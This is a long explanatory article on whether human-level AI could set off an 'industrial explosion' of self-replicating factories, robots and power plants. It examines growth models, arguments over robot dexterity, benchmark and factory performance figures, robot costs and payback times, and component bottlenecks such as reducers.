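# Could a world with human-level AI avoid transformative change? Robots, factories and energy

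## What is the claim, and what does it rest on?

An industrial explosion is a hypothetical acceleration of economic growth in which automated factories build more automated factories, along with the robots, computer chips and power plants they need. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar coined the name in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note from Forethought, an Oxford institute that studies the consequences of AI.

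The claim is that if AI becomes able to do the cognitive work that people do, at a price that competes with wages, physical output could double roughly every year, where a doubling now takes decades. This is because such AI could also operate machinery, and that machinery could make every physical thing that production requires, including more machinery. Damon Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches that figure without assuming any other new technology or that AI becomes smarter than people.

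### Why labour holds growth back today

Factories can make more machines but not more workers, so if a firm doubles its machinery and can't find anyone to run the new machines, they sit idle.

Twice as many workers with twice as many tools and factories produce about twice as much, a property economists call constant returns to scale. As 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* explains, the same workforce in a factory twice the size produces less than twice as much. A common textbook formula makes output equal to K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where K is capital (machines, buildings, infrastructure) and L is labour. Under this formula, doubling both doubles output, but doubling capital alone raises it by only 26%. With a fixed workforce, an economy would need eight times the capital to produce twice as much.

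So there is little point in building machines much faster than the workforce grows. By Binder's estimate, the United States consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, and most of what it reinvests only replaces worn-out capital. Human-level AI would change this because an economy could then manufacture labor (L) as well as capital (K).

Computers have multiplied enormously without speeding up economic growth, which seems to count against the argument. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman, whose ideas appear in much of this literature, explains that computers have so far done only a small portion of the tasks in an economy. Billions of times more arithmetic is worth little when the other inputs it needs stay scarce, whereas doubling the human population adds to every kind of work at once. Shulman estimates that each doubling of computing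 power has historically brought roughly a fifth of a doubling in the computer industry's revenue. If he is right, that fraction should rise towards one or beyond as AI takes on more kinds of work, a prediction that is one of the few parts of the argument anyone can check in advance.

### Once round the loop

The argument starts with a stock of chips running human-level AI. The AI operates robots, excavators, cranes, trucks and machine tools, and uses them to dig ore, smelt metal, and build factories and power plants. The factories make more robots and chips, and the power plants supply the electricity to run them. The new chips run more AI workers, which operate the new robots, and the cycle repeats with more chips, robots, factories and power plants.

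Forethought expects an array of machines, spread over many factories, that can reproduce only as a group. Each makes parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so no single robot has to copy itself. The robots don't have to look like people, though many early ones might, since most existing equipment suits human bodies.

Robots matter because AI confined to data centres would eventually run out of useful work. 80,000 Hours imagines a world in which everyone already has a hundred PhDs checking every small decision, so one more chip would earn less than it cost to make. Robots would let additional AI workers do useful physical work, including making more chips.

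### How fast counts as explosive

Human-level AI means AI that can do the cognitive work people do, as well as they do it and at a competitive cost. Binder calls this artificial general intelligence (AGI) and says current systems are not close to it. The cost condition matters because if AI matched a good engineer but cost ten times the engineer's salary, most engineers would keep their jobs and the loop would not be built.

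Transformative change means change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, here mainly a roughly tenfold or greater rise in the growth rate of output. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines explosive growth more precisely, as growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the total value of what the world produces. The present rate is about 3%.

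A quantity growing continuously at a rate g per year doubles every 0.69/g years, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. At 3% a year, it doubles every 23 years (0.69/0.03). At 30%, it doubles every 2.3 years, or every 2.6 years if the growth compounds only once a year. An economy that doubled every year would be growing at more than twice Davidson's threshold.

Davidson's figure measures the value of output, while Binder's measures physical output, such as steel, machinery and electricity. Binder chooses not to convert it into GDP, because goods that machines make in rapidly growing quantities would also become very cheap. Someone could therefore accept that physical production might double every year and still doubt that measured GDP would grow by 30%.

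### Where the argument comes from

Binder computes the fastest rate at which an economy can grow by feeding its output back into production. The method comes from John von Neumann's *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, a study of an expanding economy. Von Neumann said he had first presented the model at a Princeton seminar in 1932. According to Carvajalino's *The Genesis of John von Neumann's 1937 Growth Model Paper*, it appeared in German in 1937. The English version followed in 1945.

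In 2001 the economist Robin Hanson added machine workers to a standard growth model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. With parameters he considered conservative, growth in the model rose from 4.3% a year to 45%, enough to double the economy every 18 months.

Davidson compared the idea with ten thousand years of economic history. For most of that time, more output led to more people, more people had more ideas, and growth sped up. Growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. Around 1880, families in richer countries began to have fewer children as output rose, and growth stopped accelerating soon afterwards. AI workers would restore the link between output and labour, because an economy could again use more output to produce more workers. Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 is "plausible but far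 from certain".

Shulman brought the argument to a wider audience in two long interviews. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, a 2023 episode of Dwarkesh Podcast, he described the feedback loops by which AI could speed up its own development. The interview also covered how quickly robots from existing factories could take over the economy. In 2024 he told 80,000 Hours that growth would stop depending on the size of the human population and depend instead on how fast the machine economy could copy its own components. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimated in 2025 that the number of robots might at first double in about a year. In 2026, Binder combined von Neumann's method with the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other.

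These recent authors work closely together. Binder's longer calculation, *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, grew out of a project Holden Karnofsky started, and Davidson commented on it. Karnofsky had also prompted Davidson's 2021 report, which Shulman reviewed. Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with suggesting one of its two ways of estimating the doubling time. Their agreement on a figure of about a year is therefore some evidence for it, but weaker evidence than the same agreement among researchers with no ties to each other.

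### The conventional forecast

Most economists expect far less. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, estimated in 2024 that AI would add a total of about 1% to US GDP over a decade, an amount that ordinary growth adds within months. According to Binder, the estimate is so low because it assumes AI's abilities will stay near their 2023 level for the whole decade.

That assumption no longer describes AI well. By August 2026, Binder could point to original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics, and to researchers at the leading AI companies who had largely stopped writing their own code. But AI is still not human-level, and Acemoglu's forecast does not contradict the industrial explosion, because it concerns AI that helps with some tasks, while the industrial explosion begins with AI that can do all of them.

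Longer forecasts are cautious too. In the most comprehensive survey Davidson could find, every expert thought it 90% likely that average growth in output per person would stay below 5% a year until 2100. He adds that the respondents did not specialise in such long forecasts and nobody had asked them to think about advanced AI.

Binder's series goes further and treats any prediction of slow growth as a prediction that full automation will not happen. This seems too strong. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments on both sides, assumes full automation and predicts some acceleration, but concludes that the acceleration might be short and might end before growth reached 30% a year.

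### With and without further invention

The phrase "industrial explosion" covers a conservative claim and a much stronger one. In the conservative claim, AI and robots replace workers but production methods otherwise stay the same. Binder uses American methods as of 2017. Output then grows at a constant rate, though that rate may be high. In the stronger claim, AI also does research, machines become easier to make, and the growth rate itself keeps rising. Forethought reasons that if robots became twice as easy to make, their growth rate would double. Based on cost trends in other industries, it guesses that this would happen after the number of robots had doubled one to five times. Its upper bound on speed, a doubling in days or weeks, is based on the breeding rates of fruit flies and rats and is much more speculative.

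Hanson's model shows how much can turn on the difference. In his equation, steady growth equals

(technology growth + h × population growth + c × yearly fall in computer prices) ÷ (1 − k − c)

where h, c and k measure how strongly output responds to human labour, computers and all other capital. He sets technology growth at 1% and population growth at 1.5%, and lets computer prices halve every two years, a continuous fall of about 35% a year. Before machine intelligence h is 0.25, c is 0.02 and k is 0.5, which gives 2.07% ÷ 0.48, or 4.3%. Afterwards computers take over labour's role, so h drops to zero and c rises to 0.27. The result is 10.4% ÷ 0.23, or 45%.

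If computer prices stay constant, the same equation gives growth of 1% ÷ 0.23 after full automation, which is 4.3% again, so growth no longer explodes. This is because Hanson assumed diminishing returns. In his model, doubling every input multiplies output by only about 1.7. In Binder's tables, doubling every input doubles output, so a machine economy can grow quickly just by copying itself.

The conservative claim therefore depends heavily on constant returns to scale. *Explosive growth from AI automation* accepts constant returns for all physical inputs together, but notes that these include energy and land as well as machines and labour. If some inputs cannot expand, the returns to expanding the rest are less than constant. The review estimates that explosive growth requires returns to labour and capital of at least about 0.68, where 1 means constant returns, and judges that they are currently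 well above that.

Trammell and Korinek, two economists who study growth under advanced AI, also locate the main effect in production. They find that automating production alone would raise the growth rate dramatically. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone. Some familiar objections therefore apply to fewer claims than they seem to. If new ideas are getting harder to find, for instance, that weakens the stronger claim but doesn't affect Binder's calculation, because his economy needs no new ideas.

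Binder makes one large exception to "no new technology" by assuming that the research needed to create AI and robotic workers is already done, and that the AI needs computing power comparable to estimates for the human brain. His calculation is conservative about everything after that point.

### The premises

For human-level AI to lead to an industrial explosion, five further things have to be true.

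1. AI can do physical work. Binder argues that a system able to do every remote job already has the spatial reasoning and real-time control that machinery demands. Forethought expects physical tasks to fall later than cognitive ones, partly because data on them is expensive to collect.

2. Robots are cheap, and their production can grow quickly. The research group Epoch AI, as 80,000 Hours reports, put a general-purpose robot costing under $10,000 into a standard growth model and got growth of 30% a year. The chips that control the robots have to multiply along with them.

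3. Energy and materials keep pace. Sunlight reaches the Earth at thousands of times the rate at which people use energy, as Shulman notes, but an economy still has to build the equipment to capture it, and to mine the metal for that equipment.

4. No essential work stays human. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in a paper on AI and economic growth, warn that what limits growth may be whatever is essential and hard to improve. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, argue that such weak links would tame a growth explosion. In Hanson's model a small remainder of exclusively human jobs only stretches the doubling time from 18 months to 27. His equations, though, let more of everything else make up for scarce human labour, and the weak-link argument denies exactly that.

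5. Nobody stops it. Governments could forbid the robots or delay them, and Binder concedes that people may choose not to allow explosive growth, though he doubts that every country would hold out. The physical premises settle whether output could double every year. Whether it would is partly a matter of law and politics, and partly of what the machines' owners do with the output: if they consumed nearly all of it, growth would stay slow however capable the robots were.

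## Could human-level AI do physical work through robots?

Human-level AI could probably do most industrial work through robots, because people already do skilled work through remote-controlled machines. Binder points out that operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. Operators have also built underwater structures with remote-controlled submersibles, and surgeons have operated through robots. In each case the machine was strong and precise enough and a person supplied the skill, so an AI that could replace the person could do the same work.

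Rodney Brooks's company iRobot sent 18-kilogram robots to Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant after the 2011 accident there. Brooks, a roboticist who is sceptical of much of the current enthusiasm for robots, recalls that they opened doors, entered the reactor buildings and sent back pictures while their operators stayed at a distance.

Remote control of robots has stayed rare because it saves no labour. Every machine still needs an operator, who usually works more slowly than by hand. In *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (2026), people took about 7 seconds to pick up a pen by hand and about 31 seconds through a robot that had software assistance. They succeeded in all 40 attempts either way.

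The argument is weakest where it assumes that human-level AI would have the operator's skill. Binder reasons that remote jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation already require an AI to predict how objects will move. But an animator never has to react to a bolt slipping out of a gripper. A better reply is that operating a robot from a control room is itself a remote job, so an AI that couldn't do it couldn't yet do every remote job. This reply makes the argument partly true by definition, and AI could still master nearly all desk work years before it can operate a manipulator well.

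### Changing the work to suit the machine

Binder next argues that robots don't need to match the human hand. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch. Factories also demand dexterity partly because engineers designed them for workers with hands. A robot can have a drill built into its arm, so it doesn't have to grip one and pull the trigger.

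Warehouses have already changed in this way. Brooks notes that soft shipping packages and suction-cup grippers developed together, and suction is now the fastest way to pick up these packages.

Existing factories are harder to change. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*, a Czech report on robots in car plants, explains that most plants have passages, heights and handles meant for people. Rebuilding a plant for conventional robots often costs more than the robots themselves. This is the main reason carmakers want humanoids, robots shaped roughly like people. But an industrial explosion would consist mostly of new factories, whose designers could plan for machines from the start.

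### Touch, fingers and falls

Brooks makes the fullest case against today's robots in his September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, around 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger. Brooks describes a laboratory video in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long. He concludes that humanoids will need touch sensing far beyond anything laboratories have built.

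But she did light the match, and losing touch slowed her about as much as working through a robot slowed the people picking up pens. A robot that worked at a quarter of human speed but ran all 168 hours of the week would do about as much as a person working 42 hours. These two tasks are weak evidence for a general rule, and a robot without touch couldn't do some tasks at all. Brooks gives the example of reaching into a bag's inner pocket and finding the right object without looking.

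A reader of the essay objected that a woman born without a sense of touch lives independently and holds a job. Brooks replied that her dexterity falls well short of what factory work requires. He added that many people without arms live full lives but can't do factory jobs "without restructuring them". Binder proposes restructuring the jobs. Brooks is disputing the promise by companies such as Tesla and Figure that humanoids will take over existing jobs with no changes to the workplace. He expects plenty of robots within fifteen years, many with wheels, two-finger grippers or suction cups. He and Binder disagree less about factories than the essay's title suggests.

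Binder and Brooks disagree about robot hands. Binder calls them "already fairly good", while Brooks says nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use. This is a hardware problem that better control alone would not fix. The two-finger gripper, which dates from the mid-1960s, is still the most common robot hand.

AI might help to design the missing hardware. In a podcast interview written up by McDowell (2026), the Stanford economist Chad Jones suggested that AI could run simulations to work out "how to make a hand that can finally grip things like the human hand". He said it might take "maybe a decade of iteration" before robots were very good. Jones gave that figure in passing, without calculating it, but some delay is plausible because simulations cannot fully replace testing how physical fingers wear out in use.

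Jones gives threading wiring through the holes in a car body as an example of a job that still needs human dexterity. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*, a report on Chinese factories, estimates that humanoids are at least eight years away from wiring, welding and painting cars. Conventional robot arms already weld cars, so the estimate for welding is little evidence against automation. Wiring is a better example, because automating it would take either better robot hands or a redesigned car.

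Brooks also warns people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking robot. Such robots balance by putting energy into their legs, and a falling one can hit someone hard. Doubling a robot's height multiplies that energy by at least eight. His warning matters for care homes and shared workplaces, but a factory without people could use wheeled robots or fixed arms.

### Moravec's paradox and the shortage of data

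Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is the observation that many things people find easy are hard for machines, and vice versa. Computers beat people at chess long before any robot could fold a shirt. Brooks cites his colleague Benjie Holson's list of fifteen tasks that any eight-year-old can do. For example, a robot must hang up a dress shirt that starts with a sleeve inside out, or clean peanut butter off its own hand.

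Three months after the essay appeared, Physical Intelligence, a company that builds AI models for robots, published "Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics". The company reported solving a series of very difficult manipulation tasks by fine-tuning its latest model, which means training it further for those tasks. This is real progress, but an eight-year-old can handle a new shirt without further training.

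The paradox is about controlling robots. It is a reason to expect AI to become good at physical work late, but not to think the robots themselves are incapable of it.

One cause of the delay is a shortage of data. Language models learned from text that people had already written, and there is no similar store of recorded movement. Most new robot systems are vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that take in camera images and a written instruction and put out movements. Developers train them in several ways:

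- **Teleoperation.** A person guides a robot through a task lasting 10 to 30 seconds, hundreds of times, and the network learns to imitate the movements. Holson, whom Brooks quotes, notes that the operator feels almost no force and can do little with the fingers beyond opening and closing them.
- **Video and gloves.** People film themselves working, which is cheap but records no forces. According to *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), the robot company 1X trained a model on 900 hours of first-person video and only 70 hours of robot data. Sunday Robotics used no robot data at all, and instead collected demonstrations from people wearing special gloves.
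- **Simulation.** A simulated robot can practise at little cost, but real objects bend, slip and catch in ways that simulators capture poorly. *TurboVLA* (2026) reports 97.6% success over 2,000 simulated trials. On three delicate tasks with a real robot, the best model in *World-to-Wrist* (2026) averaged 70%. The models and tasks differ, so simulation explains only part of that gap.
- **The robot's own attempts.** Developers record what a robot does on its own and train on the results, including the failures.

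The model in *π0.7* (2026), also from Physical Intelligence, combines several of these sources. Its developers label slow or failed attempts so that the model can learn from them without copying them, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. This single model matched the company's earlier specialist models at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes. It also folded T-shirts with 80% success on a pair of industrial arms for which it had no folding data. The developers compared this result with that of operators with hundreds of hours of experience, according to ForkLog's *Former Google engineers unveil AI for robots with untrained skills*. The comparison bears directly on whether AI can replace the operator, but it covers only one task and the developers measured it themselves.

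Brooks doubts that more data of this sort will be enough. He argues that speech recognition, image labelling and language models succeeded only because engineers had already found good ways to represent sound, pictures and text. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch. This is a strong objection to current training methods but a much weaker one to human-level AI. A person can learn to operate a manipulator in a reasonable time without a library of touch recordings, and an AI that learned as efficiently as people do could do the same.

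### What robots could do in 2026

The most informative test is PhAIL, which separates the robot's limits from the AI's. The company Positronic Robotics published it in March 2026. In the test, a robot arm with a two-finger gripper moves wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. People using their bare hands moved 1,331 items an hour. People operating the robot remotely moved 330, and the best of four AI models operating it moved 64.

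So the robot and its remote controls cut the speed to a quarter, and replacing the human operator with AI cut it to a fifth of that. A perfect AI operator could bring this robot to 330 items an hour, and perhaps higher, because it wouldn't have to work through a person's controls. A more specialised system, in *Pickalo* (2026), made about 600 picks an hour with 97% success. It handled only one known type of part, which is easier, but its speed suggests that simple grippers can work faster than they do under remote operators.

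The best model in PhAIL moved only about half of its items before time ran out, and it needed help every four minutes. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026), a later paper on the test, calculates that the model was about seven times slower than a person operating the same robot when the time lost to failures is included. Even a small change, placing the camera on the side where one bin hid the other, lowered the share of items that NVIDIA's model completed by 22 percentage points.

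The people running each trial didn't know which model they were testing, so the comparison is fair. But Positronic used publicly available models and standard training recipes. The results are therefore weak evidence about the best private systems, or about robots that engineers have adapted to a single job.

Robots of that second kind do much better. The figures below come from City News Service, Centrum.cz, Chip.pl's *Robot awansował z praktykanta. Tylko jeden punkt dzieli robota Xiaomi od człowieka* (2026), Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) and Jacobs's *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*. Most of the figures originally came from the companies involved.

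| Robot and job | Success rate | Speed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi humanoid, loading nuts in a car factory | 98% (people: about 99%) | Within a 76-second cycle in March | Chip.pl |
| Kuavo humanoids, loading bearing parts | Above 98% | 35–40 seconds (skilled worker: about 15) | City News Service |
| Aitu robot, separating pieces of fabric | 97% | – | Xinhua |
| PIABOT G2, tapping holes in seat-belt parts | – | 12.9 seconds at best (worker: about 18) | Xinhua |
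| UBTech Walker S2, moving parts and boxes | – | 30–50% of a worker's productivity | Jacobs |
| Figure 02, loading sheet metal at BMW | – | About 50 seconds a part | Centrum.cz |

With a 98% success rate, Xiaomi's robot would fail about twice as often as a person. Chip.pl calculates that an eight-hour shift at Xiaomi's 76-second pace has about 379 cycles. The robot would fail in nearly eight of them and a person in nearly four. Xiaomi has not disclosed how often people had to step in, how long each failure took to fix or how often the robot needed servicing. But the robot's failure rate fell quickly, from 9.8% in March to 2% in July. Maxam (2026), in *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory*, reports that by November the company's humanoids had sorted parts for an entire shift.

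Some robots have run for longer, or with fewer errors. The company behind the DYNA-1 model reports a 99.4% success rate over more than 24 hours of continuous commercial work. The G2's maker says the robot once completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. These runs show that AI control can stay reliable for a day, but they are too short to show how well motors and fingers last. Even the Kuavo humanoids logged only about 1,000 hours in a year, roughly half what a full-time employee works.

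Soft objects are still difficult for robots to handle. In *ZERITH V2.5* (2026), a robot succeeded in 97 of 100 attempts at picking things up and putting them down, but in only 8 of 20 attempts at fitting a bag into a bin. Arkhangelskiy warns that 20 attempts are too few to rank similar models, but the drop from 97% to 40% is too large to be chance. Aitu's robots do well with fabric because each one handles a single type of cloth and product. The company's general manager told Xinhua that humanoids can perform individual processes well but cannot yet run a whole production flow without people.

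Some companies already use remote operators to help robots that get stuck. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) describes a laundry robot that worked without help 92% of the time. Physical Intelligence's customers keep a remote team to step in when needed, according to the company. When a person can rescue a robot using the same cameras and motors, the problem was the AI rather than the hardware.

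### Human-level AI without capable robots

In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman argues that an AI that could neither control a body nor do robotics research would not be human-level, because human brains do both. He is replying to people who accept that AI could do all cognitive work but deny that it would ever have capable robots. He says several capable economists first dismissed explosive growth because they had implicitly assumed a weaker AI, and some of them later changed their minds.

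Shulman then supposes that good robots are unavailable. People could do physical work under the AI's direction while it saw and heard through their phones. Since most wages don't pay for lifting and other physical movements, he expects that output could still grow enormously. But once every worker was doing this, the supply of physical labour would again depend on the number of people. This arrangement could keep production growing while engineers developed robots, but it couldn't sustain an industrial explosion by itself.

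Shulman thinks a serious objection would have to be about how long robots and factories must run before they have produced the equivalent of themselves. Someone could argue that manufacturing is already close to its physical limits, so the machinery would double every two or four years rather than every year. He doubts this, because the technology is still improving and living things reproduce much faster.

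His reply works well against the claim that capable robots are impossible, but less well against Jones's decade-long delay, because even a brilliant designer has to build hands and test how long they last. Such a delay would postpone an industrial explosion, but it would slow the explosion itself only if the resulting robots were expensive or slow to build.

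## What do robots cost, and how fast could their production grow?

A humanoid robot that could do a factory worker's job would pay for itself within months, even at prices close to today's. But billions of people do physical work, and building enough robots to do that work would take years. Manufacturers made about 15,000 humanoids in 2025, and a surge in demand could probably raise production to a few million a year within three years.

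### The parts of a humanoid

Most of a humanoid's specialised parts are in its joints. A typical joint has an electric motor, which spins fast but produces little torque, or turning force. A reducer, a set of precision gears, trades speed for torque so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. In some joints, a screw converts the motor's rotation into a straight push. Encoders measure the joint's angle, and torque sensors measure the force on it. The rest of the robot is a battery, cameras and other sensors, wiring, a frame, and a computer that controls its movements.

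A typical humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI by Denain and Rivière (2026). Robots with dexterous hands need many more. Tesla's Optimus has dozens of small motor-driven units in its hands, and if most manufacturers copied that design, each robot might need at least three times as many reducers.

Binder notes that a robot body uses the same materials as a car: steel, aluminium, copper, plastics and electronics. A robot also needs much less material than a car. Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, compares an 80-kilogram robot with a 1,500-kilogram car.

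Todd assumes that a car costs about $10,000 to manufacture, or just under $7 a kilogram. A robot that cost $20,000 to make would cost $250 a kilogram. So raw materials are probably a small part of a robot's cost, and most of the cost comes from precise parts that factories still make in small numbers.

### What humanoids sell for

Binder puts today's robot prices in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, and Todd puts them at about $100,000. But the Chinese company Unitree lists its G1, a small humanoid about 1.3 metres tall, at about $13,500.

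Unitree's accounts suggest that it really does sell humanoids at low prices. The company shipped more than 5,500 of them in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026), and its revenue from all products was 1.7 billion yuan, or about $250 million. Even if all of that revenue had come from humanoids, their average price would have been less than $46,000. Some of it came from robot dogs, so the true average was lower, and the company still made a profit. Robot dogs are cheaper still. Denain and Rivière report that Chinese manufacturers have undercut the American company Boston Dynamics by more than 90%, with the simplest models at about $1,600.

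None of these robots can replace a factory worker. Unitree sells its robots mostly to universities and government-backed projects for teaching, research and demonstrations (The Standard, *What is Unitree and why are China's humanoid robot makers racing*, 2026). A robot with good hands that could survive years of factory work would cost more to build. Tesla aims to sell Optimus for about $20,000 once it makes the robot in large numbers. Binder uses $30,000 in his main calculation and considers anything below $100,000 plausible with mass production, given what cars cost to make.

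### How soon a robot would pay for itself

Binder values a robot's work at $30 an hour. At that rate, a robot working around the clock at human speed would do about $260,000 of work a year. A $30,000 robot would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. If it replaced only one person working 2,000 hours a year, it would pay for itself in six months.

The table shows how the payback time changes with price and speed, before running costs.

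| Price and speed | Working around the clock | Replacing one 2,000-hour worker |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000, human speed | 6 weeks | 6 months |
| $30,000, half speed | 12 weeks | 12 months |
| $100,000, human speed | 20 weeks | 20 months |
| $100,000, half speed | 40 weeks | 40 months |

A short working life doesn't change these payback times, but it limits what the owner earns afterwards. Over two years of continuous work, a $30,000 robot would do work worth more than 17 times its price. A $100,000 robot that replaced one worker would do $120,000 of work in that time, leaving little for repairs. At half speed, it would wear out before it paid for itself.

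Running costs moderately lengthen the time a robot takes to pay for itself. Todd estimates that a humanoid uses about 3 cents of electricity an hour, and that maintenance costs a third of the purchase price each year. He estimates that running the AI would cost up to $10 an hour at first, based on the price of an OpenAI model from 2024, and expects that cost to fall quickly. With all three costs included, the $30,000 robot working around the clock would repay its price in nine or ten weeks instead of six.

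The robot's ability matters much more. In the PhAIL test, the best AI model moved objects at about a twentieth of the speed of people using their bare hands. A $30,000 robot that slow would need more than two years of continuous work to earn back its price, even with no repairs. This is why cheap humanoids haven't already filled factories, and why the calculation depends heavily on human-level AI.

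The $30 an hour is also today's price for human labour. In a country where the same work costs $10 an hour, every payback time in the table would triple. If robots became plentiful, competition would drive down the price of the work they do. The six-week figure is therefore a guide to how eagerly companies would buy the first capable robots. The number of robots would not necessarily double every six weeks, because making more of them also takes materials, machine tools and factories.

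### How many robots manufacturers make

The consultancy Omdia estimates that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoids in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026). Omdia's total is probably too low, because it includes 4,200 from Unitree, well below the number in Unitree's own prospectus. Denain and Rivière estimate 16,000.

Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports that Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 worldwide and Counterpoint Research more than 22,000, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed more than 30,000 for Chinese companies alone. Liao (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, reports that the head of another Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000.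 According to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026), the market researcher IDC estimated nearly 25,000, more than five times its estimate for a year earlier.

Manufacturers disagree about what counts as a humanoid. AgiBot, the largest, includes robots with a human-shaped upper body on wheels, but Unitree objects, according to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026). Under either definition, shipments at least tripled in a year.

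Few of these robots work in factories. In Counterpoint's figures, which El Diario Web also reports, about a third entertain people and 27% produce training data or serve research. Only 12.8% went into manufacturing and 4.9% into logistics, or about 4,000 robots in six months. Smart Analytics Global, however, says industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of shipments, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). A robot that greets visitors in a shopping centre could count as commercial, which may explain much of the gap.

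Companies' targets are a poor guide to future production. Tesla planned to build 5,000 Optimus robots in 2025 and at least 50,000 in 2026, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*. Omdia's estimates for 2025 put Tesla, Figure and Agility Robotics at 150 to 500 robots each, so Tesla reached at most a tenth of its target. Bank of America's forecast of 18,000 humanoids worldwide was much closer.

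Conventional industrial robots, most of them arms fixed in place, are far more common than humanoids. About 5 million are now in operation, and factories installed more than 600,000 in 2025, 354,000 of them in China, according to the International Federation of Robotics report *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). The federation expects installations of 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, a rate of growth that would double annual installations in about ten years. It also reports that companies shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, up 24%, and that nearly half of those move goods. New factories designed for machines could use many robots of both kinds, so the industry that would supply an industrial explosion is much larger than the number of humanoids suggests.

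Market researchers expect humanoid production to keep growing fast without a sudden breakthrough. IDC forecasts that more than 510,000 humanoid robots a year will be made by 2030, according to Xinhua's *China's Unitree launches IPO process amid humanoid robotics boom* (2026). Output would have to almost double every year to reach that number.

### What a surge in demand could do

Denain and Rivière ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They assume that buyers would want almost unlimited numbers of robots, that money would no longer limit manufacturers, and that people would still manage and staff the factories without the new robots' help. The study therefore describes the start of an industrial explosion, before robots have begun to build one another in large numbers.

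Denain and Rivière first look at how much production has accelerated after past shocks, such as the Second World War and the war in Ukraine. In the cases they consider most comparable, the annual growth factor became 1.4 to 2.2 times as large. Production of wheeled robots, for example, has lately grown by a factor of about 1.2 a year. A shock at the low end would raise this to about 1.7, doubling production every 16 months. For mature products such as robot arms, wheeled robots and drones, they estimate doubling times of 10 to 16 months. This range depends on which cases one chooses, because across all six in their main list, the growth factor became between 1.2 and almost 5 times as large.

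Production of humanoid robots has recently doubled every six months, but it started from almost nothing, and most buyers don't use them for productive work. Denain and Rivière therefore assume that the doubling time lengthens to about nine months by the end of 2027, when output would be about 200,000 a year. If the surge in demand came then, accelerations like the historical ones would raise production to between 10 and 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

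They then estimate that a robot factory takes at least 6 to 9 months to build in China, more often 10 to 12, and usually two years or more in the West. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 10 million square metres of floor space, or about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people could build these factories, and another 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. Those are small numbers for an industry of that size, so labour would hardly limit the expansion. The wait for the first new factories would delay it, because companies would be building factories rather than robots for most of 2028.

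The robotaxi company Waymo faces this kind of delay. Its cars can already drive themselves, but a speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* expects it to take years before most taxis are driverless, because the company needs more factories and regulators' approval. A robot that repaid its price in weeks would attract far more investment than a taxi. That money could pay for many factories at once, but it could do much less to shorten the wait for the first ones.

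### The scarcest parts

Denain and Rivière also compare how many of each part a humanoid needs with how many the world makes each year. They assume a fairly simple humanoid without very dexterous hands. The table shows how many of these robots makers could build if they bought the entire current supply of each part.

| Part | Purpose | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | Gears for heavily loaded joints, such as the thighs | 500,000 |
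| Cycloidal reducers | Gears often used in elbows | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | Compact gears for wrists and fingers | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | Measuring the force on a joint | 1,250,000 |
| High-resolution encoders | Measuring a joint's angle | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | Turning rotation into a straight push | 1,500,000 |
| Servo motors | Moving the joints | About 4,500,000 |

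Reducers are the tightest limit on humanoid production. Each of these humanoids needs six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million a year, enough for 500,000 robots. Other industries need reducers too, so today's limit is lower. Cameras, bearings, wiring and batteries are much easier to find. A million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of the cameras that factories make each year.

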